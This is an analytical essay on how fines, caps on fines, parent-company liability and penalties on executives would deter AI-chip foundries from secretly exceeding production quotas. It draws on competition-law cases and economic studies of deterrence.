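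Alberini and Austin wanted to know how common such arrangements were. They compared the severity of chemical spills between American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states that held polluters liable even if they had not been careless rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt such laws, which at first hid the laws' effect. After correcting for this, they found that the laws did reduce the severity of spills. They also found signs that companies were passing dangerous work to smaller firms with less to lose in order to avoid liability, and thought the practice widespread.

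### Fines that vanished in Germany

A company may also wait until it has been caught before moving its assets out of reach. In 2014 Germany's competition authority fined 21 sausage makers a total of €338 million for fixing prices, Fox Business reported in *Germany*. Two companies in the Zur Mühlen group owed €128 million of that. The law firm Fieldfisher reported in *German Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt)* that after they appealed, the group moved their main assets to other companies it owned and then liquidated the two that owed the fines. The authority dropped the case against them in October 2016, and they avoided paying.

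The Bundeskartellamt's *Sausage gap* (2017) reports that the agency had to revoke fines on three more companies after they too had reorganised: €99.6 million on Bell Deutschland, €6.9 million on Sickendiek and €3.2 million on Marten. The five companies together avoided about €238 million, or 70 percent of all the fines in the case. The businesses had moved their assets to companies that German law did not hold responsible for the offence, and had not become poor.

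Germany closed the gap in 2017 with an amendment that the law firm McDermott described in *Game Over for the „Sausage Gap“*. The authority can now fine a parent company for its subsidiary's offence and pursue the business that takes over an offender's assets. The amendment came too late for the sausage fines, but it shows that legislators can prevent this kind of evasion fairly easily. A quota law would need similar provisions from the start, because a foundry could reorganise during an appeal, which might take years.

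### Whether large companies would do this

A company could protect its wealth from fines by pledging its assets to lenders, selling the right to future income, or hiding money abroad. It could also sell its buildings and machines to an investor and rent them back, which would let a foundry go on making chips in plants that a government could not seize. The American law professor Lynn LoPucki, in *The Death of Liability* (1996), thought that such tactics would eventually make the whole system of liability ineffective. White's *Corporate judgment proofing* summarizes the argument as a claim that American businesses could increasingly operate without putting their assets at risk.

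White disagreed. Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* reports that White found no evidence in the data that companies were using these techniques more often. A large company has good reasons not to use them. Banks and suppliers want to deal with a company that has something to lose, and will charge more or demand guarantees if it does not. Rearranging a listed company's assets is expensive and hard to keep secret. A foundry that suddenly pledged all its plants to lenders would also make inspectors suspicious.

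The disagreement is partly about which creditors are at risk. Mooney, in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, agreed with Schwarcz that companies were unlikely to use these tactics against people who bargain with them at arm's length. The more likely victims are people who never chose to deal with the company, such as those it injures. A government collecting a fine is in a similar position because it cannot demand security before the offence. The government benefits if banks require a company to keep plenty of assets, but not if the banks take a claim on those assets.

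White's evidence is reassuring about deliberate asset-stripping by the largest companies, but it does not show that large companies can always pay. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) lists three American companies that faced claims for cleaning up pollution: Lyondell Chemical ($4.8 billion), Asarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of its claims.

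### Making parent companies pay

If a subsidiary cannot pay, the law can hold its parent liable. Shavell recommended extending liability to others who have assets and can control the offender, because they will then use that control to reduce the risk. Courts normally treat a company as legally separate from its owners, but they make exceptions, for example when a parent has used a subsidiary to commit fraud. Legislators can make parents liable in more cases.

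Akey and Appel used a change in American pollution law to test how much parent liability matters. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleaning them up. It did not define when a parent company counted as an operator, and federal appeals courts disagreed. Some held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others did so only in the exceptional cases that ordinary company law recognises. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, which gave parents more protection where courts had used them and changed little elsewhere.

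The study covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in other regions. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that general changes in a company or in the use of a chemical would not distort the result. In the five years after their parents gained protection, plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste onto land than the others did. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer of the process changes that reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production.

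This is good evidence that companies respond when the law protects a parent's assets. The effect was particularly strong for plants with listed parents, which suggests that large public companies do not ignore such protection. Investors seem to have noticed the protection too. Shares in the parents with the most to gain from it rose by about 1 percent around the time of the court's hearing.

But the increase was modest, and most of it came from a minority of companies. It was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts and in parents close to financial distress. A profitable foundry is in a very different position. The companies in the study also saved money by neglecting precautions, which managers can do without thinking of themselves as criminals. Falsifying production records to hide thousands of wafers is more deliberate, but a gain of billions of dollars is a much greater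 temptation. The study supports making parents liable, but it is not a basis for predicting how often a chipmaker would break a quota if they were not.

### A chip plant in a joint venture

A foundry might hold a plant in a separate company for ordinary reasons, such as sharing the cost with customers. Suppose such a joint venture owns a plant worth $20 billion and owes secured lenders $14 billion. The foundry owns half of the remaining $6 billion, and its partners own the rest. The plant makes covert wafers and sells them to the foundry at cost, so the foundry collects the whole gain of $2 billion. If the law can punish only the joint venture, the most the foundry can lose is its $3 billion share. At a 50 percent chance of punishment, its expected loss is $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain, so it goes ahead. If the law can fine the foundry itself, a $4 billion fine at the same 50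 percent chance is enough to cancel the gain.

The foundry's partners could lose their own $3 billion and would get nothing from the covert wafers, so they have a strong reason to inspect the plant's accounts and report what they find. This protection against cheating disappears if they share the profit, and it is weak if they are passive investors who leave production entirely to the foundry.

The foundry's liability could depend on how it ran the plant. Under *Bestfoods*, appointing a subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are normal supervision and do not make the parent liable. A parent can be liable if one of its own employees directly controls the plant's operations, or if it operates the plant jointly with the subsidiary. A court that applied this test to a quota would probably hold a foundry liable if its engineers decided which wafers to make. The court would find it harder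 to hold a foundry liable if it had licensed its process to the joint venture and left local managers in charge.

A quota law could avoid most of these disputes by naming the responsible companies in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers need a licence to produce above a set level. Governments could refuse the licence unless every company with a controlling stake in the plant accepted liability for the plant's fines. The joint venture's debts would then matter much less, because the government could collect from the foundry's other plants and profits if a court in the foundry's home country would enforce the fine.

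## The case that legal caps on fines bind first

A government that can reach all of a foundry's wealth may still be unable to impose a deterrent fine, because most competition laws cap fines. Critics of these caps argue that large companies reach the legal limit long before they run out of money. Consistent with this view, many of the price-fixers in the study by Craycraft and colleagues could have paid far more than American courts demanded. *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence* (Houba, Motchenkova and Wen, 2011) reports that Wils, like Buccirossi and Spagnolo, considered the European and American limits too low to deter cartels.

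A quota law might well take its maximum fine from competition law. According to *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025), other jurisdictions often use the American and European rules as templates. The European Union has a turnover cap, which limits a fine to a share of a company's yearly sales.

### How the European cap works

Article 23(2) of Regulation 1/2003 caps the fines that the European Commission can impose for intentional or negligent breaches of EU competition law at 10 percent of a company's total turnover in the preceding business year (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2009). Within that limit, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The cap applies to each infringement separately, so a company that runs two unrelated cartels can be fined up to 10 percent for each.

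The 10 percent figure comes from Regulation 17 of 1962, the first set of rules for enforcing European competition law, and is six years older than Becker's essay on crime and punishment. Article 15(2) allowed fines of between 1,000 and 1 million units of account, an early European accounting currency, or a larger sum up to 10 percent of turnover. The 2003 regulation replaced Regulation 17, dropped the fixed amounts and kept the percentage.

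The "preceding business year" is the one before the Commission's decision, which may come long after the offence. Suppose a foundry has sales of $60 billion in the last year of a covert run, and the decision comes four years later, after a slump cuts its sales to $40 billion. The cap is then $4 billion instead of $6 billion. If a company is growing quickly, as makers of AI chips have been, the delay raises the cap.

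The cap is usually based on the turnover of the whole group. The European Commission uses the consolidated sales of the highest parent company that it holds liable and all of that parent's subsidiaries. The European Court of Justice explained in *Musique Diffusion française* (1983) that all sales count because the cap is meant to keep a fine in proportion to the company's size, and only total turnover indicates that size even roughly. Counting the whole group's sales also prevents a foundry from lowering its cap by putting covert production in a small subsidiary.

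A subsidiary's own turnover can still set the cap for offences committed before it joined the group. The National Law Review describes a €19.25 million fine on YKK Stocko Fasteners, a subsidiary of the zip maker YKK. The fine was well over 10 percent of the subsidiary's own sales. The Court of Justice held that, for the offence in the years before YKK bought Stocko, the Commission had to apply the cap to Stocko's sales alone. A foundry that bought a plant with a history of covert production might get similar protection for the earlier years.

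Regulation 1/2003 sets a much lower cap, 1 percent of turnover, on fines for obstructing an investigation. Obstruction includes giving misleading answers, producing incomplete records and breaking an official seal. That would be a weak penalty in a quota law, because a foundry would hide wafers made over quota mainly by falsifying records, and inspectors might prove the falsification but not the production. The Commission can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to admit inspectors or end an infringement. A year of refusal would cost up to 5 percent of annual turnover, which may be less than a foundry could earn from covert chips in that year.

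The Commission also cannot normally impose a fine if five years pass after the infringement ends without any action to investigate it. A foundry that stopped exceeding its quota and kept the violation secret for five more years could avoid a fine.

### A fine above the gain but under the cap

The Commission calculates fines under its 2006 guidelines. It starts with the company's sales of the product concerned in the last full year of the infringement and takes up to 30 percent of them, with a minimum of 15 percent for cartels. It multiplies the result by the length of the infringement in years. For cartels it then adds a single amount of 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive. Finally, it adjusts the total for factors such as repeat offending or a minor role.

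Duration used to affect fines much less. According to *Boeteregeling voor misbruik van monopoliepositie vernieuwd*, a question-and-answer text from 2006, the earlier guidelines started with a lump sum and added 10 percent for each year. Under the newer guidelines, the basic fine for a five-year infringement is roughly five times the fine for a one-year infringement.

This method would produce low fines for covert chips. Suppose a foundry with a yearly turnover of $60 billion sells $2 billion of covert chips a year for three years. If three-quarters of that revenue is gain, as in the earlier example of a chip that costs $5,000 and sells for $20,000, the foundry gains $4.5 billion. At a rate of 20 percent, the basic fine is $1.2 billion, and the additional amount for cartels would bring it to $1.6 billion, about a third of the gain. Even the highest rates would give a fine of only $2.3 billion.

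Under point 31 of the guidelines, the Commission considers whether to raise a fine so that it exceeds the improper gain, if it can estimate the gain. Mondaq's *New Commission Guidelines on Fines* describes both this and another possible increase for companies with large sales of other products. In the example, the Commission could use point 31 to raise the fine from $1.6 billion to more than $4.5 billion.

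The turnover cap still overrides the increase. Point 32 requires the Commission to reduce any fine above 10 percent of turnover, as the American law firm Skadden (2015) explains. The foundry's cap is $6 billion, so the Commission could take back the whole $4.5 billion gain and up to $1.5 billion more. But if the chance of punishment is 30 percent, the fine would have to be $15 billion to deter the foundry. With a fine at the cap, the foundry expects to lose $1.8 billion and keeps an average profit of $2.7 billion.

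Even without the cap, Point 31 would not deter violations reliably. It is meant to make the fine larger than the gain, but such a fine deters reliably only if punishment is certain. Becker's model requires dividing the gain by the chance of punishment, and Point 31 does not call on the Commission to do this.

As soon as the guidelines appeared, Bos and Schinkel (2006) argued that the cap would leave little scope for applying them effectively. They found that the cap would bind even when the affected European sales were a small part of a company's worldwide turnover. For a five-year cartel, a rate of 20 percent for each year plus an additional amount of 20 percent gives a fine of 120 percent of one year's affected sales. That exceeds the cap if those sales are more than about 8 percent of the company's worldwide turnover.

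A similar threshold exists for covert wafer runs. Let s be covert sales as a share of the foundry's yearly turnover, and m the part of those sales that is gain. A fine at the cap can deter a one-year run only if

p × 10% ≥ m × s.

With m at 75 percent and a 25 percent chance of punishment, a fine within the cap can deter a run only if the run brings in no more than 3.3 percent of turnover. At a 50 percent chance, the limit is 6.7 percent. If a run lasts three years and inspectors have only a 25 percent chance of ever catching it, the limit falls to 1.1 percent a year. So a fine capped by turnover can deter a small run in a well-monitored plant, but not a large or long one that the foundry can hide.

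Higher fines can still have some effect under a cap. The 2006 guidelines exposed many companies to higher fines but kept the 10 percent limit, so their effect is a partial test. Haucap and colleagues used a database of 1,304 cartels between 1990 and 2017 to compare how overcharges changed inside and outside the EU. The guidelines seem to have reduced overcharges in the EU, which suggests that many cartels had been facing fines well below the cap. The evidence is weakened by overcharge estimates that come from sources as different as court decisions and historical case studies. Lower overcharges also make cartels less harmful, but may not bring the authorities any closer to stopping them altogether.

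### When another wafer adds nothing to the fine

A cap on the total fine can also encourage a company that is already breaking the rules to break them on a larger scale, because the fine stops rising once it reaches the cap. Economists call the extra penalty that discourages a larger violation marginal deterrence.

Suppose each wafer yields 50 AI chips and a gain of $750,000, and a quota law sets a fine of $3 million per covert wafer. With a 30 percent chance of punishment, the expected fine is $900,000 per wafer, which is enough to deter a small run. But if the foundry's total fine is capped at $6 billion, it reaches the cap at 2,000 wafers. Each further wafer still earns $750,000 but adds nothing to the fine. Above 2,400 wafers, the foundry expects to profit from the run as a whole, and at 4,000 wafers its expected profit is $1.2 billion.

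Limited assets had the same effect in the earlier example of a foundry that could pay no more than $5 billion, but a legal cap can protect even a company with $50 billion.

Wils answers this objection by arguing that larger violations are easier to detect. If so, the chance of punishment rises with the size of the violation, and the expected fine keeps growing after the fine itself reaches the cap. In the example, the chance of punishment would have to reach 50 percent at 4,000 wafers and 75 percent at 6,000 to deter the violation. At 8,000 wafers the gain equals the cap, so punishment would have to be certain, and above that even certain punishment would not deter.

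The answer is more convincing for chips than for cartels. A cartel can raise its prices by 20 percent instead of 10 percent without involving more people, though its customers may complain more. A foundry that doubles a covert run needs twice as much high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and buyers for twice as many chips. Each of these creates records or witnesses. It is hard to say how quickly the risk of detection grows, and a foundry that has already falsified its production records may find the second thousand wafers easier to hide than the first.

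Houba and colleagues asked how an authority should set fines if the chance of detection does not rise with the size of the offence. They modelled a cartel that chooses its price each period, faces a fixed chance of detection, and starts again after paying any fine. The authority sets a fine for each price, up to a legal limit. They assumed that this limit is too low to prevent the cartel altogether, so the authority can at best push the price down.

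If the authority imposes the maximum fine whatever the price, the members pay the same for a large overcharge as for a small one, so they choose the highest price at which no member is tempted to undercut the others. The authority does better by lowering the fines for smaller overcharges, so that charging more raises the fine. Steven Shavell and Louis Wilde had each made this point in 1992 about an individual choosing between two crimes. Houba and colleagues extended it to groups, to a continuous range of offences, and to legal limits that vary with the offence.

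For a single foundry, the calculation is fairly simple. Let Gmax be the gain from the largest run it could manage and Fmax the legal maximum fine. The foundry can always make the largest run and accept the worst penalty, so no schedule of fines can hold its expected profit below

Gmax − p × Fmax.

Suppose the largest run would earn $6 billion, the maximum fine is $8 billion and the chance of punishment is 25 percent. The foundry can count on an expected profit of $4 billion. The authority imposes no fine on a run that earns $4 billion or less. Above that, it sets the fine so that the expected penalty equals the gain above $4 billion. A run that earns $5 billion carries a fine of $4 billion, and only the largest run carries the full $8 billion. Every run that earns between $4 billion and $6 billion leaves the foundry with the same expected profit, and slightly higher fines at the top would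 make it prefer the $4 billion run. If every wafer earns the same amount, covert output falls by a third.

Houba and colleagues concluded that minimum fines do harm because they make small violations less attractive compared with large ones. They still thought raising the legal maximum was generally right, because it lowers the profit a cartel can be sure of.

It would be hard to persuade two rival governments to adopt such a schedule for chips. A run that earned the foundry $4 billion would go unpunished, so the real quota would be the official one plus that run, and a rival government that had accepted the official number would feel cheated. The result is more useful as a warning against imposing the maximum fine on every overrun, since a foundry that had already incurred it would have no reason to stop.

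German law does something similar but milder. Germany also has a 10 percent limit, and its competition authority used to calculate a fine and then cut it to the limit if it was higher. The National Law Review reports that the Federal Court of Justice rejected this approach and treated 10 percent as the top of a range. Judges usually reserve the top of a range for the worst cases, so a company that commits a lesser offence can still be fined more for a worse one. But a range lowers the fines for middling offences without raising the maximum, so it cannot deter a run that would be profitable even after a 10 percent fine.

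### Specialised and diversified companies

A turnover cap gives the most protection to companies that sell little besides the product concerned. Suppose two companies each gain $1.5 billion from covert chips and face a 30 percent chance of punishment, so the deterrent fine is $5 billion. One is a specialised foundry with a turnover of $20 billion, and the law limits its fine to $2 billion. The other is a conglomerate that also sells phones and televisions and has a turnover of $200 billion. Its cap is $20 billion, so an authority could impose the full $5 billion.

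Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo studied such differences in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013). They argued that a cap based on total sales makes diversification more costly for companies that might break the law, because each new line of business raises the fine they could face. A conglomerate could respond by selling its chip division or never building one. Principles on the website of the French Autorité de la concurrence (2020) advise competition authorities to keep some discretion over the size of a fine instead of following an automatic formula. That discretion could reduce some of these differences, but it cannot lift a fine above a legal cap.

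For chips, the distortion would favour TSMC, the company that it is most important for a quota to restrain. TSMC sells little besides chips, whereas Samsung's consumer electronics add to its turnover and so raise its maximum fine. But TSMC's sales are so large that the difference would matter only for a big run.

Bageri and colleagues also criticised fines set as a share of affected sales, because they can raise a cartel's price. Suppose a cartel can sell 150 − P units at $P each, and each unit costs $50 to make. Without a fine, its most profitable price is $100. If it expects to lose 20 percent of its revenue in fines, that price rises to about $106. The cartel loses a fifth of its revenue but still pays all of its production costs, so it gains by producing less. A fine set as a share of profit would leave the price at $100.

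A foundry breaking a quota would respond to a fine based on revenue mainly by changing which chips it makes. Suppose the expected fine is 50 percent of covert revenue. A chip that costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000 still earns $5,000 after the expected fine, while a chip with the same cost that sells for $8,000 loses $1,000. The fine would deter the foundry from making the cheaper chip but not the expensive one, which is probably more powerful. A fine based on the foundry's gain would be proportional to the profit on each chip.

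### Maximum fines in other laws

The Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, caps fines for companies at $100 million, but 18 U.S.C. 3571(d) lets a court fine up to twice the gain from an offence or twice the loss to others. Prosecutors used this provision against the Taiwanese display maker AU Optronics. The provision covers federal crimes in general, so it would apply to quota violations if Congress made them a crime and did not exempt them.

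A maximum fine of twice the gain preserves marginal deterrence, because it rises with each additional wafer. But it deters a company only if the chance of punishment is at least 50 percent, whatever the size of the violation. The alternative maximum, based on loss, might not help, because the main harm from a covert AI chip is a danger to security, which is hard to express as anyone's financial loss. Prosecutors must also prove the gain or loss to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, as *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) requires for any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. A court may not use either maximum if doing so would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

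American sentencing guidelines avoid much of that work by starting from 20 percent of affected sales. Haucap and colleagues explain that this figure rests on an assumed gain of 10 percent from price-fixing. The same starting point would be far too low for covert chips, where the gain in the running example is 75 percent of sales.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a likely model for new AI laws, though it has no rules on how many chips a company may make. It caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so in a quota law it would be useful against a small subsidiary with hardly any sales but would make no difference to a major foundry.

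Asian competition laws are more relevant to chipmakers, and they vary widely. Taiwan's Fair Trade Act limits ordinary cartel fines to NT$50 million, which is trivial for a foundry, but allows fines of up to 10 percent of the previous year's sales in serious cases. An amendment that took effect at the end of 2021 doubled South Korea's maximum cartel fine to 20 percent of affected sales. Japan's standard fine is 10 percent of affected sales over as many as ten years, with higher rates for repeat offenders and ringleaders.

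Under China's Anti-Monopoly Law, amended in 2022, the authorities confiscate a violator's illegal gain and fine it 1 to 10 percent of its previous year's sales. If a violation is especially serious and has especially severe effects, they can multiply the fine by two to five. The maximum fine is therefore half of the previous year's sales.

The table applies each maximum fine to a foundry whose covert chips bring in 5 percent of its turnover for one year. The foundry gains 3.75 percent of turnover. The last column gives the lowest chance of punishment at which the maximum fine would cancel that gain, assuming all the foundry's sales count and ignoring confiscation.

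| Law | Maximum fine | Share of foundry's turnover | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | 10% of group turnover | 10% | 37.5% |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% | No chance is enough |
| United States | Twice the gain or loss | 7.5% | 50% |
| Taiwan (serious cases) | 10% of yearly sales | 10% | 37.5% |
| South Korea | 20% of affected sales | 1% | No chance is enough |
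| Japan (standard rate) | 10% of affected sales | 0.5% | No chance is enough |
| China (ordinary cases) | 10% of yearly sales | 10% | 37.5% |
| China (gravest cases) | 50% of yearly sales | 50% | 7.5% |

The Korean and Japanese rules deter poorly here because they were designed for cartels, whose gain is a much smaller share of sales, though they do at least make each additional wafer more expensive. The ranking changes for a larger run. If covert chips brought in 20 percent of turnover, the gain would be 15 percent of turnover, and no fine under the European or Taiwanese cap could deter the run. The American maximum would deter it only if the chance of punishment were at least 50 percent, and the Chinese maximum for the gravest cases only if the chance were at least 30 percent.

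The choice of which sales to count can matter as much as the percentage. Switzerland's *Cartel Act Sanctions Ordinance* (2004), available on droit-bilingue.ch, caps fines at 10 percent of turnover over three years but counts only sales in Switzerland. The three-year period makes the cap sound stricter than the European rule. Most of a Taiwanese foundry's customers are abroad, so a Taiwanese quota law that counted only domestic sales would leave most of the foundry's revenue out of the calculation.

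### The defence of caps

One argument for a cap is that a penalty should be proportionate to the offence. If authorities multiply the fine to make up for violators who escape, the company they catch also pays for the others. *The optimal level of fines* (2011), by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that a justice system may disapprove of making a criminal pay €5,000 for a crime that cost society only €1,000.

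Courts also make mistakes, and a cap limits the damage to an innocent company. Let q be the chance that a foundry is punished even though it kept to its quota. Obeying then costs q × F on average, and the deterrence condition becomes

(p − q) × F ≥ G.

If a violation gains a foundry $4.5 billion, and the chance of being fined is 30 percent for a violator (p) and 2 percent for an honest foundry (q), the deterrent fine is about $16 billion. It would be $15 billion if honest foundries were never fined. An honest foundry would expect to lose about $320 million to wrongful fines, and might respond by producing well below its quota or by not making AI chips. A cap of $6 billion would reduce that expected loss to $120 million but would leave the violation profitable.

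A ruinous fine hurts people who had no part in the offence. Houba and colleagues' reasons for caps include protecting jobs and avoiding bankruptcies that leave fewer competitors in the market, contrary to the aim of competition law. The concern about bankruptcy is much greater for a foundry as dominant as TSMC, whose customers could not simply move their orders to another plant.

Governments that adopted a quota would still want the chips it permitted. A fine that shut down a foundry would cut output far below the quota and might damage the economy of a country whose cooperation the agreement needed. Some supporters of an AI pause would accept a halt in AI chip production, but few would want to stop production of chips for cars and hospital equipment.

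Finally, a cap limits the power of officials. The European Commission claims wide discretion within the bounds of Regulation 1/2003 in its 2006 fining guidelines (*Leitlinien für das Verfahren zur Festsetzung von Geldbußen*, cited here in German). An EU court accepted a similar discretion partly because the Commission had to stay within the turnover cap, according to a summary in the legal database Lexploria. The court considered 10 percent reasonable given the interests at stake in fighting cartels. Without a maximum, a company could not know in advance what it risked, and a government might use a quota violation as a pretext for crippling a foreign chipmaker.

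### What the critics answer

Buccirossi and Spagnolo's main reply, as Houba and colleagues summarise it, is that a cap set too low leaves a cartel free to charge any price, or at best deters small overcharges while leaving large ones profitable. A cap meant to keep punishment proportionate therefore gives the most serious offenders the lightest penalty relative to their gain. Buccirossi and Spagnolo also held that price-fixing always causes more harm than the cartel gains in profit, so a fine high enough to stop all of it would not prevent any worthwhile conduct.

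The second point carries over to chips only if the quota is sensible, since a covert AI chip might be used for valuable medical research. But a government that wanted more such research could raise the quota.

Proportionality can also mean that an authority should do no more than it needs to achieve its aim, which is how Houba and colleagues define it. In that sense, it would forbid a $50 billion fine where $15 billion was enough, but it does not support a maximum below the deterrent fine. The objection that one offender pays for those who escaped is about fairness and is harder to answer. A government can reduce this unfairness by spending more on inspection, since at a 75 percent chance of punishment the fine need be only a third larger than the gain.

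Preventing bankruptcy is a weak reason to cap fines by turnover, because turnover is a poor guide to what a company can afford. A chipmaker with profits of 40 percent of turnover could pay a fine of 10 percent of turnover from three months' profit. The same fine would take five years' profit from a company that earned 2 percent. The European Commission already has a better tool for companies in difficulty. In exceptional circumstances, it can reduce a fine if the company shows that the fine would seriously threaten its viability, that insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets, and that there are specific economic and social circumstances. According to a Commission factsheet (2021), it examines each company's circumstances in detail, with the aim of treating companies equally and preserving deterrence. Since this protection exists, a turnover cap mostly benefits companies that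 could have paid more.

Bankruptcy also need not close a plant. Courts can keep an insolvent company running while its creditors take it over or sell it, and a foundry's machines and engineers would be as useful to the new owners as to the old. The shareholders would lose their investment, which is the purpose of the fine. But the transition would be risky because a foundry depends on continuous production and its customers' trust, so a government might still prefer to let it pay in instalments.

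Buccirossi and Spagnolo's proposal to reward informers would remove much of the conflict between deterrent fines and the legal cap for cartels, because a fine of roughly 6 percent of one year's affected sales can never exceed 10 percent of total turnover. It would help less with a single foundry, where the fine needed to deter a covert run can exceed the cap even when informers make punishment likely. At a 60 percent chance of punishment, the cap is too low to deter any one-year run that brings in more than 8 percent of turnover.

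The risk of punishing the innocent is a better argument for a low maximum in doubtful cases than in every case. A quota law could keep a turnover cap for negligent overruns, such as those from a misjudged yield, and set the maximum for deliberate concealment at a multiple of the gain. A multiple of four would allow a deterrent fine whenever the chance of punishment was at least 25 percent, and the maximum would rise with every additional wafer. Prosecutors seeking the higher maximum would have to prove that the foundry had falsified its records and how much it had gained.

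## The case for adding other penalties to fines

A law could set the maximum fine at four times the gain and still cost the people who ordered a covert wafer run nothing, because the company pays it. Some writers conclude that a fine on the company should not be the only penalty, whatever its size. Polinsky and Shavell would raise fines as far as possible before using penalties that cost more to impose, but in their model the offender pays the fine. In a foundry, shareholders would pay the fine for extra wafers that managers ordered.

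### Managers who gain when the company loses

A manager can gain from committing a crime even when the risk is too high for the company. Coffee (1981) gives the example of a manager who has to meet a profit target. If the manager breaks the law, the company has a 40 percent chance of being convicted, which most shareholders would find too high. But a manager who obeys the law has a 50 percent chance of being fired for missing the target. The manager may well choose the crime, because the company's conviction would hurt the manager only indirectly.

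Prosecuting the manager as well has a limited deterrent effect when refusing to break the law can lead to dismissal. Suppose the manager considers a conviction three times as bad as dismissal, and expects a 25 percent chance of conviction for breaking the law and a 75 percent chance of dismissal for refusing. The two threats are then equal, and any lower risk of conviction makes the crime the safer choice.

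Coffee thought that most corporate crime began in lower and middle management, because headquarters sets profit targets and lets the managers below decide how to meet them. He cited a chemical company that dumped mercury into the Niagara River. The plant's manager apparently feared that headquarters would close the ageing plant if it needed new equipment to comply with the rules.

A large enough fine gives a company reason to police its own managers, but Coffee doubted that companies always could, since staff can hide some offences from their employer as well as from the state. He also cited role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks in small groups than alone, which is some evidence against the idea that managers are too cautious to risk a large fine.

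Under a chip quota, this argument is stronger for small violations than for large ones. A plant manager trying to make up for a bad quarter might pass off a few hundred extra wafers as ordinary production, but somebody senior would have to explain the revenue from a run worth billions.

Senior executives can hint that staff should cut corners without giving an order that a prosecutor could prove. Coffee's *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability* (2021) therefore proposes penalizing executives as a group. If a court found that a convicted company had not taken the law seriously, it would restrict incentive pay for the company's executives during a period of probation. Ten executives who each expected $5 million a year in share awards would together lose $150 million over three years, so each would have a reason to watch the others.

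In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) uses the drug company Valeant to show how such pay can encourage risk. Its chief executive received $1 million a year in cash, plus shares that depended on the three-year return to shareholders. A return below 15 percent earned no shares, and a return of 45 percent or more earned about 1.2 million. At 44 percent, one more percentage point was worth over 400,000 shares. Valeant bought medicines that had no clear competitor and raised some of their prices by 600 percent or more. The pay scheme is a plausible explanation for this conduct, though one company's example cannot prove it.

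Critics object that good executives would leave a company that could not pay them bonuses. Coffee answers that much of an executive's value lies in knowing one particular company. This answer is less convincing in chipmaking, where the few companies with leading plants would gladly hire a rival's experts. Coffee concedes that, in practice, prosecutors may need a settlement more than the company does and so may be unable to insist on the restriction.

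### Who else bears the cost

The second reason Coffee gave in 1981 is that other people end up paying a company's fine. Shareholders lose first, because their shares fall in value. Bondholders and other lenders are left with claims on a riskier company. If the fine threatens the company's survival, it may lay off workers who gained nothing from the crime. Where competition is weak, the company may also raise prices to recover the money from customers.

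A standard objection to the points about workers and customers is that a fine for past conduct does not change which prices or staffing levels are most profitable, so a well-run company would leave both alone. Coffee replied that companies tolerate waste in good years and cut it when money runs short, and that lenders may refuse to replace the cash a convicted company has paid out. A foundry would probably cut investment. A $10 billion fine could delay a new plant, making car and phone manufacturers wait longer for chips unrelated to AI.

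Judges also keep fines low to limit the harm to bystanders. In 2022 Coffee cited the British bank Standard Chartered, which pleaded guilty in the United States to violating sanctions on Iran. The bank allegedly gained about $7 billion from the illegal transactions and paid $674 million in penalties. If the chance of being caught had been 25 percent, the deterrent penalty would have been $28 billion, which Coffee thought would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank. A penalty that spared bystanders could be larger, even if the company's wealth and the legal maximum stayed the same.

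Coffee also notes that share prices rarely fall when authorities announce a record fine. Facebook's rose 1.8 percent on the day of its $5 billion fine in 2019. He takes this as a sign that large companies can absorb such fines. But a price change on the day of an announcement shows only how the news compared with what investors expected, and Coffee accepts that the loss often comes earlier, when investors first hear that a prosecution is likely.

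### Punishing the company and its staff together

Coffee rejects prosecuting only the managers, because a company may be better at pushing its staff into crime than the state is at deterring them. A company that faced no penalty itself could freely threaten to dismiss employees who refused to break the law.

Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, also want to punish both the company and the individuals responsible, and explain how each penalty supports the other. A company can detect wrongdoing among its staff more cheaply than the government can, and a fine gives it a reason to look. Individuals need separate penalties because an employer can do little worse than dismiss them, and dismissal does not deter someone who expects to change jobs before anyone finds out.

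The company must also do better by reporting an offence than by hiding it. Suppose a foundry's head office discovers that one of its plants has made a covert run worth $1 billion. If it says nothing, it keeps the $1 billion and faces a 25 percent chance of a $5 billion fine, for an average loss of $250 million. If the law waives the fine for companies that report themselves, hand over the gain and give prosecutors their evidence against the managers who ordered the run, the foundry breaks even by reporting. If it had to pay the fine, it would lose $4 billion overall by reporting, so it would keep quiet.

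Arlen and Kornhauser disagree with Becker about how likely punishment has to be. They draw on research in psychology to argue that people make most decisions quickly and intuitively, and tend to ignore remote risks. They cite evidence suggesting that punishment deters when its likelihood is between 25 and 40 percent. If so, a 10 percent chance of losing ten times the gain would do little to restrain an employee, although it satisfies the deterrence condition. How well this applies to a covert run depends on who decides. A technician who relabels a batch of wafers on a manager's instructions may act without much thought, but executives who plan a run for months have time to weigh the risk of punishment.

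People find it easier to break a law when the victims are distant, when many colleagues share the responsibility, and when the offence seems to help the firm. These conditions fit a covert production run well, and a foundry's engineers might also tell themselves that they were helping their country. Prosecuting individuals makes these excuses harder to believe because it shows employees that society blames them personally.

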